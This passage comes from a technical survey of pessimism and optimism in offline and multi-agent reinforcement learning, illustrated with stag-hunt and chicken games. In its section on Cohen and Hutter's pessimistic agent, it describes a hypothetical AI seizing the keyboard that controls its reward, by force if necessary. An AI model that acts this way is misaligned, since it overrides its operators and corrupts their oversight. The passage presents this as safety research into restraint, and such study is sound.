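Unseen joint actions cause problems in the target of each update as well as in the penalty. If every agent follows its new policy in the next situation, the joint action is probably missing from the data. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) reduces this problem by replacing only some of the recorded actions. Its method, SPaCQL, keeps CFCQL's penalty but computes one target in which a single randomly chosen agent follows its new policy, another in which two do, and so on up to the whole team.

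SPaCQL then averages these targets, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. It trains ten networks to estimate the same values and measures how much their estimates differ. If this difference is 0.5 with one replaced action, 1 with two and 2 with three, the weights are proportional to 1/0.5, 1/1 and 1/2, or about 57, 29 and 14 per cent. In effect, the weighting treats most teammates as doing what they did before and a few as having changed, and it allows for more change where the estimates are close.

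Jin and Montana prove that the error from departing from the data grows at most in proportion to the number of agents that depart. The contrast with exponential growth is partly due to how they measure the departure, since their measure can't exceed 1 for the whole team, while the ratio in CQL's penalty has no upper limit. Their bound also includes a large multiplying factor, which is 360 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, although true values then lie between −10 and 10. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing team sizes than for predicting the size of an error.

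The main version of the proof assumes that the agents acted independently when the data were collected. If they didn't, the bound contains an extra term for the correlation between their actions. In the example of the two governments that never kept the peace in the same month, this term is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one action at a time gives no protection in this example, because replacing one government's hawk with dove in a month when the other played dove produces mutual peace, which the records don't contain.

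The results fit this account. The table shows scores for cooperative navigation. The medium-replay data contain everything a program did while training to a medium level.

| Data | OMAR | Joint penalty | CFCQL | SPaCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 78.2 |
| Medium-replay | 37.9 | 25.5 | 52.2 | 71.9 |
| Medium | 47.9 | 14.3 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Expert | 114.9 | 12.2 | 112.0 | 111.9 |

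Across 16 combinations of task and data, SPaCQL did best on 10, including all eight with random or medium-replay data. It had no advantage with expert data, where the agents had coordinated closely. The joint penalty did worst with expert data in this task, although copying the experts would have scored about 100.

Jin and Montana (2026) train a second program to choose how many actions to replace in each situation. Its reward is higher for choices with a high estimated value and lower for choices on which the networks' estimates differ. The method needs one value estimate per update instead of one per team size, and it beat SPaCQL on 84 per cent of tasks.

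### Partners who were worse in the records

A team whose members belong to different companies may have no joint records. Jiang and Lu (2021), in *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that each learn from their own data, which leave out the other agents' actions. If the partners played badly while the data were collected, a good action can look bad. Jiang and Lu illustrate this with a game in which both agents receive the payoff shown. The actions are renamed here, and the percentages are the recorded frequencies.

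| | Second agent: Left (40%) | Second agent: Right (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: Up (80%) | 1 | 5 |
| First agent: Down (20%) | 6 | 1 |

The best joint action is Down and Left, which pays 6. But in the first agent's data, Up pays an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, and Down pays an average of 3.0. In the second agent's data, Left averages 2.0 and Right averages 4.2. The agents therefore choose Up and Right, and get 5. More data wouldn't help, because the averages are exactly right for the way the partners played in the records. But those partners are learning too, and will play better in future.

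Jiang and Lu's correction makes each agent more optimistic. A step they call value deviation multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value relative to the average, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Down yielded 6 in 40 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 2.4 and 0.6, which rescale to 80 and 20 per cent, so Down's estimate rises to 5.0.

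| Estimates based on | Up | Down | Left | Right | Joint choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | Up, Right | 5 |
| Value deviation | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Down, Right | 1 |
| Value deviation with equal starting probabilities | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | Down, Left | 6 |

Optimistic weighting alone makes the result worse here. The first agent switches to Down, but the second sticks with Right because its partner rarely played Down in the data. Jiang and Lu therefore add transition normalisation, which treats all recorded outcomes of an action as equally likely before the optimistic weighting is applied. The agents then agree on the best joint action, but they ignore how often their partners took each action in the data.

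The correction can be combined with methods that make an agent cautious about its own unfamiliar actions. Added to a method that keeps agents close to recorded actions, it raised the score of a simulated walking robot, whose joints were controlled by different agents, from 28.8 to 54.4. Added to CQL in a small StarCraft II battle, it raised the reward from 9.3 to 13.5 with random data, but made no real difference with expert data (18.9 against 19.1). An agent trained with such a combination is pessimistic about its own payoffs but optimistic about other agents' intentions.

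But the data don't identify the cause of a good outcome. If Down had yielded 6 because of a lucky roll of the dice, the correction would have raised its value just as much, even though no partner could learn to reproduce that luck. Jiang and Lu cap the correction, which limits this kind of mistake but doesn't remove it.

### Giving up the best action too early

Programs that learn by acting have the same trouble with clumsy partners. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle for a safe action because the best one gives a low payoff until the partner has learned to match it. In the invented game below, both agents again receive the same payoff. The last column gives the average payoff with a partner that acts at random.

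| Own action | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 0 | −3.3 |
| B | −20 | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The agents would do best if both played A. Early in training, each agent's partner plays almost randomly, so C looks best. Once both play C, neither gains by switching to A alone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace a series of remedies that give less weight to bad results. Distributed Q-learning, from 2000, keeps the best result an action has had and ignores worse ones. Lenient learning, from 2006, ignores low rewards, mostly early in training. Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, lowers an estimate more slowly than it raises one. If a result below the estimate moves it a tenth as far as a result equally far above it, then with a random partner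 the estimated value of A settles near 6.7 and that of C near 3.5, so the agent keeps playing A.

Zhang and colleagues regard most of these methods as rules of thumb and derive a more systematic version. They value a policy by the best result that other, better behaviour could bring, minus a penalty for how far that behaviour departs from the current policy. With their choice of penalty, an action whose payoff r depends on the partner is worth

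(1/β) · log E[exp(βr)],

where E is the average over the partner's current behaviour and β, which here has nothing to do with shares of the data, sets the degree of optimism. Economists would call this risk-seeking, because a chance of a high payoff counts for more than its probability alone would justify. When β is close to 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When β is large, it approaches the best case. In the game above, β = 0.05 still favours C, but β = 0.1 gives A a value of 2.5 and C one of 2.1.

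The researchers tested the idea on a small grid where the best joint position carries a penalty of 10 if a partner slips. Ordinary learners mostly ended up at a safer position, and optimistic learners at the best one. In a second task, where two agents balance a ball on a table, the gain was small. The best optimistic version scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary learning, and scores varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs.

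### When suspicion makes a better partner

Making β negative turns the formula into a measured form of intention pessimism. With β = −0.1, A's value falls to −10.7, while C's falls only to 1.9. Yet *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of pessimism to make agents cooperate more.

The agents share a reward, but each loses some of its own by working. In one example, both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. It ends up with 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an agent that shirks receives q on average, where q is the probability that the partner works. An agent should work if q is below 0.6. The efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, and an agent that suspects its partner of laziness works more. In the game with actions A, B and C, playing A is attractive only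 if the partner is likely to play A too, so the actions are strategic complements and suspicion does harm.

Even here, agents can be too pessimistic about each other. Qu and colleagues consider two robots that push an object towards a target one unit away, each penalised for the force it uses. With no pessimism, each robot pushes with an average force of 0.33. When the pessimism parameter and the randomness of play are both set to 1, each pushes with a force of 0.4, which is best for both. More pessimism moves the object closer to the target, but the penalty for the extra force outweighs the benefit.

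The effect also appeared in agents that learned through play. In a simplified cooking game, ordinary training produced a free-rider in all 30 runs. Agents trained against a moderately hostile version of their partner each did their share, earned more and worked well with partners they had never met. In a chasing game, the same training slightly reduced performance with familiar partners. The researchers also trained pairs of language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. For one pair, the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose from 71.0 to 84.8 per cent. The other five pairs gained between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

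### Hope between rivals

Jiang and Lu are optimistic about an agent's partners because the partners are learning too. When a team shares a reward, the agent benefits if its partners play better. Rivals may instead learn to do the agent more harm, so Zhang and colleagues limit their method to agents with identical rewards.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) lets the designer label the other player a friend or a foe. A learner expects a friend to help it get its best outcome and a foe to do it as much harm as possible. In the earlier stag hunt, the friend label leads the learner to play dove, because its best outcome is mutual peace. In chicken, the same label leads it to play hawk, because its best outcome is to attack a neighbour that gives way. If both sides label each other friends in chicken, both attack and each gets −3, so optimism about others does not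 always lead to peace.

In the stag hunt, a hopeful program risks being exploited. In the earlier war records, for example, the neighbour attacked 80 per cent of the time. A hopeful program plays dove because it expects attacks to become rare, but if the neighbour carries on as before, the program earns 2.2 less per round than it would by playing hawk. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, rational agents will take advantage of one that cooperates unconditionally. A robust agent stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other side doesn't cooperate. An offline program can learn such a rule only if its records include the other side's earlier moves and enough examples of what happened when someone responded to them.

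## An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

An offline learner stores the average payoffs of its actions, which depend only partly on the neighbour's behaviour. An agent could instead hold many complete descriptions of the world, neighbours included, and plan for the worst one that it still finds plausible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent. It combines the two kinds of pessimism, because the worst plausible world may be one in which its plan fails or one in which the neighbour attacks. The agent is a mathematical ideal that would need far too much computation to run, so the evidence about it consists of proofs, not experiments.

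### How the agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter call each description a world-model. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, a world-model assigns a probability to each observation and reward that could follow. The agent starts with some belief in every world-model on a list, which may be infinite, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. At each step it ranks the models by belief and takes them from the top until they add up to more than a share β of its total belief. It then follows the policy π that maximises

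min V(π, ν) over the models ν in this set,

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of following π in the world that ν describes. With β = 0.95, the models left out hold less than 5 per cent of the agent's belief. Maximin would leave out none, however improbable.

A world-model can depend on the whole history, so it can describe a neighbour who retaliates, learns or waits for a moment of weakness. The confidence-bound guarantees for offline learning assumed that the neighbour doesn't adapt, which this agent doesn't need to assume. Cohen and Hutter remark that the formula makes the agent look as though it believes in an adversary. That adversary picks a single world-model for everything, so it can choose the neighbour's behaviour only as part of a model that has predicted the past well enough to stay in the set.

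The agent also has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that sometimes chooses an action in its place.

### A friendly neighbour or a hostile one

Take the earlier stag hunt (c = 3, m = 2, d = 6) and an agent with only two world-models. In the friendly model the neighbour always plays dove, and in the hostile one it always plays hawk. Let β be 0.95.

| Belief in the hostile model | Models in the set | Dove's worst payoff | Hawk's worst payoff | Choice | Expected value of dove and hawk |
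|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Friendly | 0 | −1 | Dove | −0.24 and −1.08 |
| 6% | Friendly and hostile | −6 | −3 | Hawk | −0.36 and −1.12 |

When the agent's belief in hostility is 4 per cent, it puts more than 95 per cent of its belief on the friendly model, so it ignores the hostile one and stays peaceful. At 6 per cent it considers both models, plans for the worse one and attacks. An agent that weighed probabilities would stay peaceful until its belief in hostility passed 25 per cent. In chicken (m = 6, d = 2), the same increase has the opposite effect. The agent attacks at 4 per cent, when it considers only a neighbour who gives way, and backs down at 6 per cent.

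According to a rule of thumb in Cohen and Hutter's informal appendix, an agent that is X per cent pessimistic should act on a conclusion if an observer could draw it from the evidence with more than X per cent confidence. In the example, the conclusion is that the neighbour is friendly, and the agent acts on it at 96 per cent confidence but not at 94.

The formal definition is more complicated because the agent ranks individual models, not conclusions. Suppose the agent still has a 96 per cent belief that the neighbour is friendly, but divides it equally among 48 models that differ in some detail, so that each has 2 per cent. The hostile model, with 4 per cent, is now the most probable, so the agent adds it to the set first and attacks. If hostile models have a total probability of 5 per cent or more, the set always includes at least one of them, but a smaller total can be enough if it is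 concentrated in one simple model.

Even so, the agent can learn to trust, unlike a pure worst-case player. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) considers young players who meet older ones, some honest and some self-interested. A young player who plans for the worst type of opponent defects even against someone with a clear record, because cooperating with that type always lowers the young player's payoff. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, a clear record can remove the hostile models from the set.

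### Strikes without a precedent

In their main safety result, Cohen and Hutter prove, roughly, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event for the first time. They define an event as any set of histories that end with an action by the agent, such as all histories that end with a first strike. The designers don't need to describe the event to the agent or even know what it is, as long as there is a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise.

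For any event E, the proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. This is the worst possible outcome, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Until E happens, the imaginary world predicts everything as well as the true one does, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, every action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action, or lets the mentor choose if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

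To apply this to the stag hunt, we add 7 to each payoff and divide by 7. Zero reward then corresponds to a payoff of −7, slightly worse than being attacked while playing dove. In the table, we assume that the agent also keeps the hostile model.

| History so far | Dove's worst payoff | Hawk's worst payoff | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long peace, no strike | −6 | −7 | Dove |
| Many months of each | −6 | −3 | Hawk |
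| Long war, no peaceful month | −7 | −3 | Hawk |
| Neither action tried | −7 | −7 | Mentor decides |

In the first row, the agent keeps the peace even though its neighbour is about to attack in the worst world it finds plausible. One comment on Cohen's forum post about the agent calls it a conservative that won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. In the second row, experience has refuted the model in which a strike brings ruin, and the agent's remaining suspicion gives it a reason to strike. In the third, the first offer of peace is the unprecedented event. The theorem applies equally to peace and war, as does a coverage penalty.

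A single strike may not move the agent from the first row to the second, because "a second strike" is also an event that has never happened. A strike on a city is also unprecedented if there have only been raids on the border. The protection is weaker for events that take longer to describe, because the agent initially believes less strongly in the corresponding imaginary world.

The same β controls both restraint and suspicion. The probability that the agent breaks a given precedent is at most

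(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is its initial belief in the true world and c is the ratio of its belief in the imaginary world to its belief in the true one. Suppose w is 0.1 and c is 0.001. With β = 0.95 the bound is 500, which means nothing for a probability. To bring it down to 1 per cent, β must be 0.999999. But an agent that pessimistic will also keep the hostile neighbour in its set until its belief in that model falls below about one in a million. The setting that rules out an unprecedented first strike therefore makes the agent much readier for a strike that has precedents. (Cohen and Hutter point out that w can be much larger if the agent first watches the mentor for a long time.)

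In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter also argue for restraint without relying on precedents. An agent might find it plausible that its rewards depend on how satisfied its operators are, and also plausible that they depend on what somebody types at a certain keyboard. If the second explanation were true, the agent could get more reward by seizing the keyboard, by force if necessary. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations leaves the keyboard alone, because in the worst case its rewards depend on its operators' satisfaction and seizing the keyboard would dissatisfy them. They offer this only as a plausible motivation. The argument covers the worst case of seizing the keyboard but not of leaving it alone. If the agent also found it plausible that a rival was about to take the keyboard, leaving it alone would have a bad worst case too, and the agent would again face a stag hunt.

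### What the mentor changes

A pessimistic agent avoids trying things, so without help it could remain pessimistic forever. To decide whether to consult the mentor, it draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, each at random according to its beliefs. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would get by following that policy in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action.

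Suppose the agent in the earlier case, with a 6 per cent belief in hostility, is sure that its mentor always plays dove. On the rescaled payoffs, the agent's worst-case value is 0.57, from playing hawk against a hostile neighbour. In the friendly world the mentor would earn 1, which is 0.43 more. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is below 0.43 about 21 per cent of the time. The agent draws the friendly world 94 per cent of the time, so it hands over to the mentor in about one month in five and attacks in the others.

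These handovers matter most when the agent's suspicion is about an action it never takes. Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of all the models in the set eventually match the true world on what actually happens. But an agent that attacks every month never sees how the neighbour would respond to peace, so it can keep believing that a peaceful month would invite an invasion. When the mentor plays dove for a month, the neighbour's response tests that belief.

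By the performance theorem, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to or exceeds that of the mentor's, while the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. If the neighbour and the mentor both always play dove, the mentor earns the highest possible reward, so the agent must eventually play dove almost all the time.

This guarantee has two gaps in a real conflict. It doesn't limit how long the agent takes to match the mentor, or how often it attacks in the meantime. It also compares the agent with what the mentor would do from the agent's current position, however bad that position is. If an early attack started a war that nobody can end, the agent satisfies the theorem by fighting the war as well as the mentor would.

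The theorem assumes that the true world is on the agent's list of world-models, that the mentor's policy is on a similar list, and that actual rewards stay above some fixed positive number. The first assumption is hard to meet when the neighbour is another agent of the same kind. Such an agent plans with all the models on its list, which should take more computation than any one of those models allows, so a world with two such agents probably isn't on either agent's list.

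If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. That helps if the mentor would never strike first, but not if it would do so once in a hundred crises, because the agent doesn't match how often the mentor takes each action. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which yields twice as much reward as the other. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the action with the higher reward more than half the time. Similarly, an agent whose mentor rarely attacks could attack often if attacking yielded more reward.

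Cohen writes in the post that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be with β high enough for safety.

### A large possible loss instead of the worst case

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that plans using expected value instead of the worst case. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It consults a mentor at random times, less and less often, and also whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below.

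This agent treats an ordinary hostile neighbour in proportion to its probability. If it thought hostility was 6 per cent likely, it would play dove in the stag hunt, as long as the loss from an attack is no greater than the payoffs in the table. It is mostly cautious about unprecedented events. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. Under their bound, the larger L is, the more often an event must have happened before the agent will cause it without a mentor. They also improve on the 2020 agent's performance guarantee. The number of steps at which the new agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps.

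The agent could still strike preemptively if the attack it fears would be catastrophic. Suppose L is 999 and a catastrophe means a reward of −L from then on. The agent acts for itself only if some policy keeps the probability of catastrophe below 0.2 per cent. If peace and a strike each carry a 1 per cent risk, the mentor decides. But if a strike would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, and strikes are familiar enough not to count as novel, the agent may strike on its own.

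### Robust decision processes

Planning for the worst of several possible worlds is older than Cohen and Hutter's agent. Reinforcement learning's standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's current situation and action determine the probabilities of the next situation. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with a version in which the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. The agent maximises its expected return under the worst probabilities in the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Grand-Clément treats this as a game between the agent and an opponent who picks the probabilities.

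In most of this work, the opponent may choose the worst probabilities for each situation separately, a condition called rectangularity. This makes good policies much easier to compute, but it also means the agent may guard against a combination of behaviours that no single consistent neighbour would show.

Cohen and Hutter's definition requires one world for the whole plan, but the algorithm in their appendix takes the minimum again at each step, so the two can give different answers about whether to go to war. Suppose the stag hunt lasts two months, the loss from playing hawk is 4.5 instead of 3, and the set contains two models. The neighbour attacks only in the first month in one model and only in the second month in the other.

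Under the definition, the agent faces a single attack. If it starts with dove and then responds to what it has seen, its worst total is −6. If it starts with hawk, its worst total is −7, because it may waste a month of aggression on a peaceful neighbour and then face the attack anyway, so it starts with dove. Under the step-by-step rule, the imagined neighbour attacks in both months, although neither model predicts that. Two months of dove would then total −12 and two months of hawk −9, so the agent attacks.

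Cohen and Hutter have a different objection to the 2005 methods. These methods assume that the agent already knows the approximate probabilities in every situation, so somebody must have observed the failures that the agent is supposed to avoid. Offline methods can't assume this knowledge either, so they have to define the set of plausible worlds from their data.

### Training against an adversarial model

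*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) builds the opponent into offline learning. Its program, RAMBO, first uses the recorded data to learn a model that predicts the next situation and reward. It then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and altering the model to make the policy do worse, while still requiring the model to fit the data. This requirement constrains the model where there are records, but the opponent can change its predictions freely where there are none.

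On twelve sets of simulated robot data, RAMBO scored 826 in total, compared with 767 for CQL and 694 for the same program without the adversarial updates. In maze tasks, it scored only 67, compared with 304 for CQL.

RAMBO uses its model of the environment as the adversary, whereas earlier methods trained a second agent to push the robot or disturb its actions. If the recorded environment contains a neighbour, the adversary can change the neighbour's behaviour along with everything else, but it does so separately for each of the program's own actions.

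In theory, the average squared change in the model's probabilities, weighted by how often each action appears in the data, must stay below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001, the neighbour attacked in 20 per cent of recorded rounds, and the adversary may change only the probability of an attack. The table uses the original stag hunt. Its last column shows an adversary that must use the same probability for both actions.

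| | 4% dove records | 96% dove records | Same probability for both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of attack if the program plays dove | 36% | 23% | 23% |
| Assumed chance of attack if it plays hawk | 23% | 36% | 23% |
| Dove's worst expected payoff | −2.15 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Hawk's worst expected payoff | −1.46 | −1.72 | −1.46 |
| Choice | Hawk | Dove | Dove |

With few dove records, the program attacks because it plans for a neighbour who is more aggressive when the program is peaceful. Both sides move at once in this game, so no real neighbour could behave like that. If the adversary were limited to what a neighbour could do, it would have a single probability of attack, estimated from all the records, and the program would choose dove with either set of data. RAMBO's pessimism can therefore look like suspicion of the neighbour, but like CQL's, it depends on which of the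 program's own actions are rare in the data.

In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022), the adversary chooses action values rather than a model of the world. Among the values that roughly fit the data, it picks those that make the new policy look worst relative to the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy always scores zero in this comparison, so, under idealised conditions, the learned policy is never worse than the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues prove that this holds for any strength of pessimism, whereas methods that lower a policy's absolute value need careful tuning to achieve it. Although the training takes the form of a game, this is own-value pessimism, because the adversary can give peace a low value but never represents an attack by anyone.

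### Adversaries that choose other players' behaviour

Researchers have also added worst-case planning to Markov games, in which several agents act at once and together determine what happens next. Papers differ in what the worst case includes. In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024), each agent plans for the worst transition probabilities but takes the other agents' policies as given. A government that reasoned this way would prepare for bad weather on the border but rely on its forecast of the neighbour's plans. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the set of possibilities depend on the agents' current policies, so it also covers other agents' departures from those policies. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses the same idea, with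 each agent responding to the combined uncertainty from all the others.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) guards against the worst opponent and the worst environment together, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Assuming the worst of an opponent is reasonable in such games, but not in the stag hunt, where the neighbour also prefers mutual peace.

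*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary choose only the other players' behaviour, and limits how far that behaviour may depart from equilibrium. Its example is a self-driving car approaching a family at the roadside. With no suspicion, in one equilibrium the car keeps its speed while the family waits, which ends terribly if the family crosses after all. With complete suspicion, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. When each side allows for a departure of 11 to 65 per cent, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits.

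The same rule gives a more gradual result in the stag hunt. If both sides normally play dove and each allows for a probability ε that the other attacks, dove is worth −6ε and hawk −1 − 2ε. Dove remains the better choice until ε reaches 25 per cent, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent, with β = 0.95, attacks once its belief in hostility reaches 5 per cent.

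## Finding equilibria of a bargaining game from recorded play

The methods described so far train one agent, or a team that shares a reward. With records of both sides of a conflict, a learner can instead search for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The most a player could gain from such a change is called its regret. Mutual peace is an equilibrium only if neither side would gain from a surprise attack, so recommending peace as an equilibrium requires knowing what a surprise attack would bring.

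### Records of one-sided deviations

A single agent can learn a good policy from data that cover that policy and little else. Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that finding an equilibrium requires broader coverage. Their example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with the actions renamed.

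| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Down | No records | 0.75 |

Payments lie between 0 and 1. If Down and Left pays 0, the equilibrium is Up and Left, because Row would get less by switching to Down and Column would pay more by switching to Right. If Down and Left pays 1, the equilibrium is Down and Right. The data cover the equilibrium in both cases, but they omit Down and Left, whose payment determines which equilibrium is correct. However many records a learner has of the other three combinations, in at least one of the two games the players could gain a total of 0.25 or more by deviating from the learner's answer.

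The data must therefore cover the equilibrium and every combination that arises when one player departs from it. Cui and Du call this unilateral concentration. They prove that this condition is sufficient for zero-sum games and that no weaker coverage condition is sufficient.

In the conflict game, a learner can confirm that mutual peace is an equilibrium if the records contain mutual peace and attacks by each side on a peaceful neighbour. It doesn't need records of mutual war. But a century of unbroken peace isn't enough, because that record fits both the earlier stag hunt and the earlier game of chicken. Mutual peace is an equilibrium in the stag hunt, where a surprise attack earns −1, but not in chicken, where it earns 3.

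There are far fewer one-sided deviations than joint actions. If five agents have three actions each, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises has ten one-sided deviations, so only 11 of the 243 joint actions matter, counting the equilibrium itself. With ten agents, it's 21 of 59,049. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that covering these deviations is also enough in games with many players whose interests only partly conflict.

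Part of the improvement comes from applying one penalty to a whole set of policies instead of a separate penalty to each joint action. Suppose the players randomise evenly over 100 joint actions and the data contain 100 records of each. If the penalty is 1/√N, where N is the number of records, each joint action gets a penalty of 0.1, and the average penalty is also 0.1. The overall average rests on 10,000 records, so a single penalty on it is 0.01. With this change, the data requirement contains the sum of the players' action counts (15 for the five agents) instead of the product (243) that older methods had. But the bound also contains a factor for coverage. If the five agents acted at random in the records, each joint action has a share of 1/243 and the coverage factor is at least 243, so the bound still includes a factor at least as large as the product.

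The data need to cover every deviation only in the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) derives a guarantee that trades off how well the data cover a deviation against how close that deviation is to a player's best response. In some games, this guarantee is much better than one that depends on the worst-covered deviation.

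### When one side's loss is the other's gain

In a zero-sum game, a lower bound on one player's payoff gives an upper bound on the other's. If Row expects to receive 0.5, plus or minus 0.2, Row's cautious estimate is 0.3, which is also the best case for Column, who would lose only 0.3.

The algorithm in Cui and Du's zero-sum paper uses this by solving two games. For Row, it subtracts a penalty from every payment, with a larger penalty where there are fewer records, and takes Row's strategy from that game's equilibrium. For Column, it adds the penalty instead and takes Column's strategy. In the example with the missing combination, Row's game has a 0 in the empty cell, so Row plays Up and is guaranteed to receive at least 0.25. Column's game has a 1 there, so Column plays Right and is guaranteed to pay at most 0.75.

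The two kinds of pessimism coincide here. When Row has few records of a payment, it lowers its estimate of that payment. The Column in Row's calculation then finds that cell more attractive and steers towards it, so Row prepares for an opponent who exploits the gaps in Row's knowledge.

This imagined opponent is also the reason for the coverage condition. In the usual proof, summarised in *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026), the cautious player's loss is at most the estimation error when it plays its equilibrium strategy against that opponent's reply. Nobody knows the reply in advance, so the data have to cover every possible reply.

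Caution guarantees each player a minimum payoff but doesn't by itself produce an equilibrium. Up and Right gives a payoff of 0.5, and each player could gain 0.25 by switching, whatever the payoffs for the combination missing from the records. Only records of that combination would fix this. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* likewise makes pessimistic estimates for both players of a zero-sum game and combines them in a single solution.

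### When interests only partly conflict

In the stag hunt, both sides get 0 from mutual peace, but a government can lower its estimate of its own payoff to −1 without changing its estimate of the neighbour's. If it also lowers its estimates of the neighbour's payoffs, the effect depends on which ones. The government will be more suspicious of an attack if it thinks the neighbour gains less from peace, and more trusting if it thinks the neighbour gains less from attacking.

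Researchers have mostly responded by being pessimistic about regret. To be sure a player's regret is low, a learner has to compare a high estimate of the player's payoff from its best deviation with a low estimate of its payoff from the current policies. Cui and Du's method for general games adds up these worst-case regrets over the players and picks the policies with the smallest total. They believe their method was the first offline learning algorithm to use optimistic estimates. Zhang, Bai and Jiang use upper and lower bounds the same way, and point out that single-agent methods need only the lower ones.

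This rule assumes that the other players are self-interested and might find their best deviation, but not that they want to do harm. It doesn't favor peace, however, as an example with invented error margins shows. Suppose that in the stag hunt, the records establish the payoffs from mutual peace and mutual war to within 0.1, but include so few one-sided attacks that the estimated payoffs from such attacks could be off by 3.

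| | Mutual peace | Mutual war |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated payoff to each side | 0 | −3 |
| Lowest plausible payoff | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Estimated payoff from deviating | −1 | −6 |
| Highest plausible payoff from deviating | 2 | −3 |
| Worst-case regret | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 for war comes from the error margin on war's own payoff, which could plausibly be as high as −2.9. Both outcomes are true equilibria with no regret, and both sides prefer peace, but the rule picks war. Holding fire while the other side attacks has such a low payoff that even a large error in the estimate couldn't make it worthwhile, whereas an error of the same size could make a surprise attack profitable. If the margin on one-sided attacks fell below 1.1, peace and war would tie at 0.2.

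All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. In other games, as Cui and Du note, equilibria can differ in value, and regret alone doesn't distinguish the good ones from the bad. Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Their method has to check every candidate set of policies in the worst case, and computing even an approximate equilibrium of a general game is believed to be intractable when the payoffs are fully known.

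### How COffeE-PSRO learns to bargain

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned pessimism about regret into a practical method and tested it on a bargaining game. Two players divide a pool of five to seven items of three types. Each player has private values for the items, so both can gain from a good division, but each would like a larger share. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and both get zero if neither has accepted after ten turns. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by only 1 per cent.

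The method extends policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which builds a set of strategies one at a time. PSRO simulates the strategies against each other, enters the average payoffs in a table and picks a mixture that is close to an equilibrium of that table. It then trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the mixture, adds it to the set and repeats. Standard PSRO needs the real game for these simulations. An offline version can run them in a model of the game learned from recorded play, but then a new strategy may succeed only by exploiting the model's mistakes.

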